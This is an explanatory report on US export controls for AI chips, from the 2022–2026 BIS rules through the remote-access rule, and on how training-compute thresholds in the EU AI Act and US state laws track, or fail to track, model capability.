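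The Bureau of Industry and Security began with memory sold separately, adding controls in December 2024 on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor. This made it harder for Chinese firms to build their own AI chips, but the controls did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell its H20 chip. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its link speed, a measure officials had dropped 18 months earlier. By August the government had begun granting licences for the H20.

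### January 2026: two limits on one chip

The first published rule to use memory bandwidth alongside TPP loosened the controls. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse any licence to send a restricted AI chip to China. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), it reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. So does AMD's MI325X, whose specifications give a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The MI325X is so close to the TPP limit that officials probably chose the number to fit existing products rather than deriving it from an estimate of harm.

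A chip escaped the 2022 rule if it was below either cutoff, so Nvidia had to reduce only one number. To get the lenient treatment in 2026, a chip has to be below both of that year's cutoffs, so one whose arithmetic figure exceeds 21,000 cannot qualify by having slower memory.

Designing a new chip just under the line would not help either, because only models already on the US market when BIS published the rule are eligible, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the exporter must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. Under the rule's definitions, any traffic between a processor and its memory that the exporter leaves out of the chip's link speed must count toward its memory bandwidth, so a designer cannot hide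 fast memory by renaming the connection. Exporters must report link speed, but the rule sets no cutoff for it.

BIS also capped exports of each chip model to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped to US customers for use in the United States, measured in combined TPP from the model's first US sales to the date of the application. Since every chip of one model has the same TPP, this is the same as counting chips. A company that had shipped 100,000 H200s in the United States could apply to send up to 50,000. The cap rises with American sales whether or not the danger has changed. It suits the rule's other purpose of stopping exports from delaying American orders.

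### November 2026: from chips shipped to computing supplied

All these limits applied to chips that crossed a border. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. Chinese firms had done this for years. The speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

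Renting was legal because BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Shipped hardware was a fair guide to the computing power a foreign company could use when cloud computing was a small business, but it became less accurate as the cloud grew. Researchers at a Washington think tank wanted Congress to settle the agency's authority, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* assesses a bill that would do so.

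The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in November 2026 that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on shipments by using data centres in third countries. It still regulates hardware. A company needs a licence to export or transfer restricted chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers a change of use after delivery. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas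 data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. In H200s that is:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre would reach the cutoff with about 330 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, each with a TPP of about 36,000. The count covers one data centre or several "linked" ones that share work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm advises clients to comment on both the cutoff and the method for combining sites.

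TPP is a rate, like an engine's horsepower, so the cutoff limits how much computing capacity a customer can reach, not how much computing it does over a month or a year. Training a model depends on both capacity and time. A company can rent 750 H200s for a year and stay under the cutoff, but renting 800 for a weekend would put it over. If the 750 chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in the year, close to the level at which European law places extra duties on a newly trained model. A capacity limit is practical, though, because a data centre can check it when it signs a contract and does not have to meter each job.

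The rule also leaves out memory bandwidth, which BIS had started to count ten months earlier. An H100 and an H200 have the same TPP, so a data centre can supply the same number of either, although the H200 reads its memory 43% faster. The rule covers only chips already on the restricted list, so a chip built to stay just below the 2023 cutoffs, as the H20 was, may not count towards the 12 million.

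The effect of the cutoff also depends on which customers' use a data centre adds together. Morrison Foerster describes computing supplied to "companies" headquartered in China, whereas Wiley's summary refers to supply to "an entity". If the cutoff applies to each customer separately, one site could serve ten Chinese companies with 700 H200s each. If it applies to their combined use, the second customer would put the site over the limit.

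### Trailing the technology or buying time

On one reading of this history, the limits always come too late. Nvidia sold the A800 for about a year before BIS closed the gap, and the H20 for a little over a year before it needed a licence. Renting remained an option for four years after the first limits on AI chips. Each new rule covered what the last one had missed, but by then sellers or programmers had moved to something else. Supporters of the controls accept part of this. CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, published a comment on the October 2023 rule saying that export controls "will remain a moving target" and that this is necessary in a field that changes so quickly.

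Another view is that a late limit can still work if it makes computing scarcer and more expensive in the meantime. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) argued that the first AI chip limits had flaws but got the scope, scale and timing right. The chips give this view some support, because a buyer needs almost seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100, along with the electricity, space and cabling to run them. Black-market prices also support it. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that a rack of servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million on the black market by early November 2026, and that both of China's sources of Nvidia computing, renting abroad and buying permitted cards, were running short.

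High prices are good evidence that Chinese buyers cannot get all the chips they want. They are weaker evidence that the limits delay Chinese developers, because they don't show how much computing those developers still get or how much sooner they would have built better models without the limits. Prices rose before the remote access rule appeared, so the rule itself cannot have caused the increase, although buyers may have expected the rule.

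The readings are compatible, and the effect of each limit depended on what sellers had to give up to get under it. In 2022 Nvidia gave up some link speed, which skilled programmers could partly replace, so that limit probably caused little delay. In 2023 it had to give up 85% of the H100's arithmetic performance, which was a serious handicap for training but a much smaller one for running finished models. The government then reversed much of the 2023 limit's effect. The H200, which BIS has been willing to consider for export to China since January 2026, has almost seven times the TPP of an H20 and 20% more memory bandwidth. This change came from the president's decision to allow the sales in return for 25% of the revenue, not from a new chip designed to fall under a cutoff.

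## Training compute as the measure used in AI law

The chip export rules are based on a chip's speed, while laws aimed at AI developers are based on training compute, the total computation used to train a model. A developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold may have to notify a regulator, publish a safety plan or hire an auditor. The European Union set its main threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and American lawmakers chose 10²⁶.

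### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, and H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation:

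370,000 × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

Utilisation is usually the hardest of the four for an outsider to guess. At 35% the same chip-hours would give only 4.6 × 10²³.

The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in all. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

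6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This amount of compute is almost four times the European threshold and 38% of the American one. The hardware formula gives a training time of about 70 days on 16,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

The shortcut formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model far above the threshold.

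The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith may have crossed the 10²⁵ threshold. Heim and Koessler thought such details mattered little, because the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows 30% in a little over two months. The margin of error matters more for a developer that plans to stop just short of the threshold.

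### What each line triggers

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of harm on an EU-wide scale. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run begins.

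A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence and comply in the meantime. It cannot cite its safeguards to avoid the classification, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, while the compute threshold stays at 10²⁵ unless the Commission changes it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. They cannot all be among the most advanced, so some will pass it without having high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them.

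A lower European threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Developers of models above it generally have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission chose the number by looking at eight existing models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The threshold is only indicative, and a model that can only transcribe speech is not covered by the rules even at 10²⁴ FLOP.

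| Rule | Compute line | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ | None | Notify the government, report on the model's security, share results of safety tests |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | $500 million for heavier duties | Publish a report with each new model and report incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
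| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | $500 million for heavier duties | As in California; large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the cost of oversight |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | $500 million for heavier duties | As in New York; from 2028 large developers also hire an independent auditor every year |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three state laws share a template. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Such a developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier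 developer and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Act's civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation, apply only to large developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute and revenue tests. It delays both the safety framework and the audit until 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit requirement as the first in any state.

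Revenue indicates who can afford the paperwork, but it is a weak guide to how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler put the chip cost of a 10²⁶ run at about $70 million, assuming a low rent of $1.80 an hour for each H100. At the same rent and 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives about $126 million. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could pay that and still avoid the heavier duties. The revenue test also responds late, because a company whose sales rise sharply in February stays in the lighter tier until the following January.

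An earlier New York State Senate text covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the compute had cost over $100 million at published cloud prices. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a training run that cost $110 million would cost about $55 million two years later and fall outside the law. The amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 dropped the cost test and added the revenue test, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls identical to California's.

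### Which operations count

Developers use compute for much more than the main training run, so two honest developers could reach different totals by counting different things. The New York and Illinois laws count the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". They include integer as well as floating-point operations, so switching to integer arithmetic would not lower the total. The EU Act mentions only floating-point operations.

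For the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic (model-written) training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. By the same reasoning, the many attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning should count. Developers can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and training separate models that score the main model's answers.

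They can also leave out the compute used to train a parent model in *distillation*, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B writes a trillion tokens of private training data for a smaller model. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the data adds about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to the smaller model's total. Training that model, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, including the generated trillion, adds 7 × 10²³. The total of 1.5 × 10²⁴ is well below the European threshold, although the smaller model learned from a parent that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train. The earlier New York text had a separate clause for distilled models, but the final one does not.

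The export rules weight each operation by its bit length, but the Commission counts all operations equally. If a developer's chips run 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, switching to 8-bit can double the training compute recorded in the same time under the Commission's count.

Heim and Koessler had two further reasons for counting only pre-training compute. The research linking compute to performance was based on pre-training, and they worried that counting fine-tuning would mean recalculating the total, and perhaps repeating the tests, for every fine-tuned version. Because the use of reinforcement learning has since grown, the lawmakers' broader count is now the better measure.

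### When a modified model counts as new

Many companies adapt models that somebody else has trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company generally becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The reason for using a fraction is that the cost of training on a given amount of extra data rises with the size of the model. Using the formula above:

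(6 × P × new tokens) / (6 × P × original tokens) = new tokens / original tokens

For a dense model, the company therefore reaches the threshold when it adds roughly a third as much training data as the original developer used. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 5.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that cutoff is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cutoff for modifying a model with undisclosed training compute could therefore be only a quarter of the cutoff for an equally large model with published figures.

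The one-third rule never applies to the original developer. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission treats all of that developer's later training as part of the same model's life. The compute from later training still counts toward the model's total, so a developer that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later uses 3 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning has exceeded the 10²⁵ threshold.

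A third is a very high bar for ordinary fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can have as much effect as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. A company could make a model much more capable this way without coming near the cutoff. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the cutoff and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so not every case has to be decided by the one-third figure.

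### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds starts from *scaling laws*, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and people are likely to rely on it more, so its failures matter more. Heim and Koessler call this premise the most important and perhaps the most controversial. Compute's other advantages as a measure are worth little without it, and later evidence suggests that the correlation has weakened.

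Training compute can be estimated before training starts, so a regulator can require protection against theft during training. Tests of the model's capabilities have to come later, once there is a model to test. Estimating compute in advance was easier when nearly all of it went into one planned run. A developer that keeps adding reinforcement learning because the results look good may cross the threshold without planning to, so the Commission asks developers to keep monitoring the total.

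A cloud company can check an estimate of training compute without seeing the model or its data, because it knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long. This check is less useful when a developer owns its data centres, because no independent company has the records.

Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer might lower its model's score on one benchmark without making the model much less useful, but it is hard to cut training compute with so little loss of usefulness.

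The last premise is that a compute threshold applies to developers who can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10²⁵ FLOP training run cost about $7 million in chips, a tenth as much as a 10²⁶ FLOP run. They acknowledge that falling prices will bring smaller developers over a fixed threshold. The state laws partly address this by imposing the expensive duties only on companies with large revenues.

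Even if every premise holds, Heim and Koessler would use compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for a closer look. They argue that the cruder the proxy, the lighter and more provisional its consequences should be. American environmental officials similarly use a contaminant's concentration to decide whether a site needs a full risk assessment. Heim and Koessler would allow a few precautions for AI models from the start, provided developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

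The laws mostly follow this advice. Under New York's 10²⁶ line, for instance, a large developer must set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how it will respond to them, but the law does not prescribe which safeguards to adopt.

But nobody is required to look closely at a dangerous model that the filter misses, whereas a harmless model that it catches can be cleared on closer review. The Commission's power to designate models below 10²⁵ operations gives Europe some protection against such misses. Under the New York and Illinois definitions, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model, whatever it can do.

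### From compute to risk

The filter depends on training compute correlating with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and each of these correlations can fail in a different way.

Scaling laws describe past results and may not continue to hold. They apply to a given type of model and training method, so they shift as methods improve. Heim and Koessler expected any break to be gradual, which would give regulators time to notice.

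Capability does not always follow loss smoothly. On some tasks researchers found that larger models did worse, although on some of these the trend reversed again with still larger models. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly, partly because of how people measure them. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get them all right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task jumps from 11% to 60%:

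0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A modest increase in compute could therefore turn a model that usually fails at a dangerous task into one that usually succeeds.

The risk from a model's capabilities depends heavily on circumstances outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it, what they are able to do, and how well the institutions they attack can cope. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a criminal break into a hospital's network or help the hospital fix the flaws first. Greater capability can also reduce some risks, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes.

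Weak links compound. If each of the three correlations were 0.8, and the relations were linear with unrelated errors, the correlation between compute and risk would be:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk (0.51²). These invented numbers illustrate how a measure can be a poor proxy overall even when the correlation at each step is quite strong.

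A regulator could avoid some of this error by measuring something closer to the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* rates capability as a better proxy than compute, and an estimate of risk as the best guide in theory. Some industries already limit risk directly. Under American aviation rules, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Estimates of the risk from AI are still far too unreliable for that, so the paper recommends using them to help set capability thresholds. Those thresholds would be the main basis for decisions about safeguards, with compute as the early filter.

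## How well training compute still tracks what a model can do

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which puts it above the European threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about a tenth as many, which puts it below the threshold. Yet DeepSeek's model scored 65.9 on an index that averages ten widely used tests, while Llama scored between 25 and 30 (Scher, 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*).

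A model with a high test score is not necessarily dangerous. But if a model as capable as DeepSeek's needs scrutiny, the threshold misses it, and if Llama no longer needs scrutiny, the threshold covers it unnecessarily. Moving the threshold would not help, because any threshold low enough to cover DeepSeek's model also covers Llama. Several changes in how developers build models can produce such reversals, and they do not all cause the same kind of error.

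### Better algorithms and data

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers express the saving as an efficiency gain and multiply it by training compute to get *effective compute*:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If training becomes three times as efficient, a model that used to take 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations takes 5 × 10²⁴, so it falls below the European threshold without losing any ability. Efficiency gains therefore increase what a model can do for a given amount of compute, which causes the threshold to miss capable models but does not by itself cause false alarms.

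*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of the gain ranging from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The lowest comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered the pre-training of models released between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used benchmark scores and got about 6-fold with its main method and 10-fold with a more direct one. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16-fold or 57-fold, depending on how the results are averaged. The last column below shows how long the compute needed for a given capability would take to fall tenfold, the difference between the American threshold and the lower European one.

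| Estimate | Gain per year | Reported range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× | 15 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct method | 10× | 2× to 400× | 12 months |
| Scher, median | 16× | 2× to 30,000× across capability levels | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted mean | 57× | As above | 7 months |

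Scher's method is the easiest to follow. For each score on the index, it lists the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The slope gives the yearly saving in compute. The other common method assumes a formula that links compute, capability and release date, and fits it to all the models at once. It uses more of the data, but its estimate will be wrong if the formula is wrong. Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, reviews the field in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. He concedes that one of these formulas treated every company's algorithms as equally good at any given date, and that correcting this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

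Small samples explain much of the spread. Some of Scher's trend lines run through only two models. Ho gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a rival model, and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or about 244 million-fold a year (5¹²).

Progress also looks faster if the first model to reach a score used compute inefficiently. A reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving Scher's results. When Scher removed both, the mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader withdrew that objection but pointed out that later models may also score better because developers tune them to the tests.

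The studies also measure different things. The 3-fold figure covers only pre-training, whereas Scher's figures include later training and measure catch-up, which is how quickly other developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. It matters more to a regulator worried about misses, because it determines how soon a model below the threshold can do what only models above it could do before. It is also less certain. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 200-fold. Ho guesses 10-fold, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

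*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and attributed about 3-fold of that to better algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. This is only partial evidence about training, because it measures the cost of running models, which can fall at a different rate.

Some of the gain from better algorithms may be available only to developers with a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the design it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, and extending the trend to 10²³ gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for most of the progress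 between 2017 and 2023. If this is right, developers with little compute benefit much less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest, which makes a compute threshold safer than those rates imply.

The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, though, so the result depends on the trend holding across another five orders of magnitude. They also did not cover better training data or reinforcement learning. Ho points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by gains from scale.

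The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5-fold a year, while efficiency improves 2-fold to 6-fold. Together they multiply effective compute by 10 to 30 a year, but a compute threshold measures only the 5-fold growth in training compute.

### GPT-5 and reinforcement learning

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal to a shift toward *post-training*, the stage after pre-training in which developers use reinforcement learning and other methods to improve a model's answers.

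Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024 researchers found ways to train models to reason through problems step by step, and these made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch gives an illustration in dollars. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training gives equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training:

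(200 + 2) / (20 + 2) ≈ 9

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time, and competitors were already ahead in coding. Epoch thinks this is why OpenAI chose a smaller model.

The evidence that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 is indirect. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations by working backwards from its benchmark scores. It gave no figure for GPT-5, and inferred the lower total from the savings from reasoning methods and the limits on OpenAI's time and chips. It called the tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies from test to test. The claim that GPT-5 used less compute is therefore fairly well supported, but the size of the difference is not.

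These figures leave it unclear which side of the American threshold of 10²⁶ the two models were on. An estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ puts GPT-4.5 below it, and GPT-5 lower still. But Epoch AI also guessed that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, at about $500 million, which suggests a total well above 10²⁶. OpenAI presumably knows, but outsiders do not, even for a model that set a new standard when it came out.

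Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's yearly spending on research computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably needed more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The European rules exclude failed experiments but count reinforcement learning, so the problem with GPT-5 is that each counted operation produced more capability than before, not that training went uncounted.

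GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it by 56 in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023. But most of the best models at the end of that period had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals.

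### Whether the reversal lasted

Epoch expected the reversal to be short. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further growth would then noticeably increase total training compute. Epoch therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, but said shortages of good training data could prove it wrong.

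Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also attributed the pause partly to a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch estimated that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work. Josh You did not expect a new pre-training run of that size before 2027.

What is known of GPT-6 fits the forecast. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), a second-hand report on a Chinese gaming site. At about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each chip and 40% utilisation, the whole cluster performs:

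100,000 × 2,250 trillion × 0.4 = 9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

At that speed it would pass the estimate for GPT-4.5 in about eight days and reach 7 × 10²⁶ in 90. OpenAI could have used fewer chips for part of the time, but it would have had to use very little of the cluster to stay below GPT-4.5. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts Epoch's data and shows the record for training compute still rising up to August 2026, though the recent estimates are uncertain.

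Training compute remains a poor guide to which tasks a model does best, even when the total is higher. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares three leading models as of September 2026. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable led on software engineering, 167 to 164. Compute figures for both models would help, but a single total for each could not have predicted that Astra would be better at mathematics and Fable at software engineering. The software engineering ranking probably matters more to a regulator worried about attacks on computer systems.

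### Inference compute

Users can also get more out of a finished model by spending more on running it. The model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. Suppose it solves a difficult task on 5% of attempts and the user can recognise a correct answer. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

A model's training compute is the same whether somebody runs it once or 50 times. A model that seems harmless on a single attempt may be dangerous when a user with a large budget runs it many times, so inference compute causes training-compute thresholds to miss some dangerous models, but it doesn't increase false alarms.

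In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging rules all lack a compute threshold for inference. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that makes up the difference by using more compute when it runs. These figures are illustrative, and the real ratio surely depends on the task. Repeated attempts help much more when an answer is easy to check, such as whether a program breaks into a computer, than when checking it requires a laboratory experiment.

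The compute needed for inference limits the danger to some extent. Barnett notes that if dangerous uses need a lot of inference compute, only large data centres can support them, and governments could monitor those. But a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so this protection depends on how much extra compute the dangerous task requires.

### Training on a larger model's outputs

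Distillation reduces training compute because a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher" model's worked answers instead of finding the same patterns in raw text. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT is small by today's standards, and the saving may differ for larger models.

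Researchers, like the European rules, usually leave the teacher model's training out of the student's compute total, so distillation inflates some estimates of algorithmic progress. Multiplying the savings from distillation by those from algorithmic progress can therefore count the same savings twice.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) explain in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that, under the Commission's guidelines, a student model counts as part of the original model if the teacher's developer made it, but not if another company did. The developers of two nearly identical students could therefore have different legal duties. Meyers and colleagues argue that a student is likely to inherit the teacher's risks even when its own compute is below the threshold, in which case the threshold would fail to cover a risky model.

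Adding the teacher's compute to every student's total would catch such cases but create many false alarms. The total for a small model that only summarises emails could exceed 10²⁵ operations because a large model wrote some of its training examples. This method would also count the teacher's training run again for every student.

Distillation cannot produce a capability that no teacher model has. A new danger that depends on scale should therefore appear first in a large model, which a compute threshold can cover, and spread to smaller ones later, though the delay may be short. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best models with downloadable weights were 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. That gap measures how quickly capabilities become freely available, not how much compute the downloadable models used, and distillation is only one reason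 they catch up.

### More models above the line

False alarms, by contrast, arise because the number of models above a fixed compute threshold keeps rising while the oldest of them fall further behind the best. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated had taken at least 10²⁵ operations to train, counting versions built on the same base model as one.

Epoch rated 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. It used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10²⁵. That method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true figure could easily be below the threshold. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch could not rule out that they were above it. The number of models above it must be much higher by now, and GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI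 Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

The list includes GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Inflection-2 at 1.0 × 10²⁵ and Llama 3.1 405B. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, few people could say what such a model might do. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, reports the Commission's explanation that it chose the threshold because it did not yet understand the capabilities of models above it well enough. Years of public use have weakened that reason for the older models. Anyone planning an attack would also have little reason to choose one of them when better models are available.

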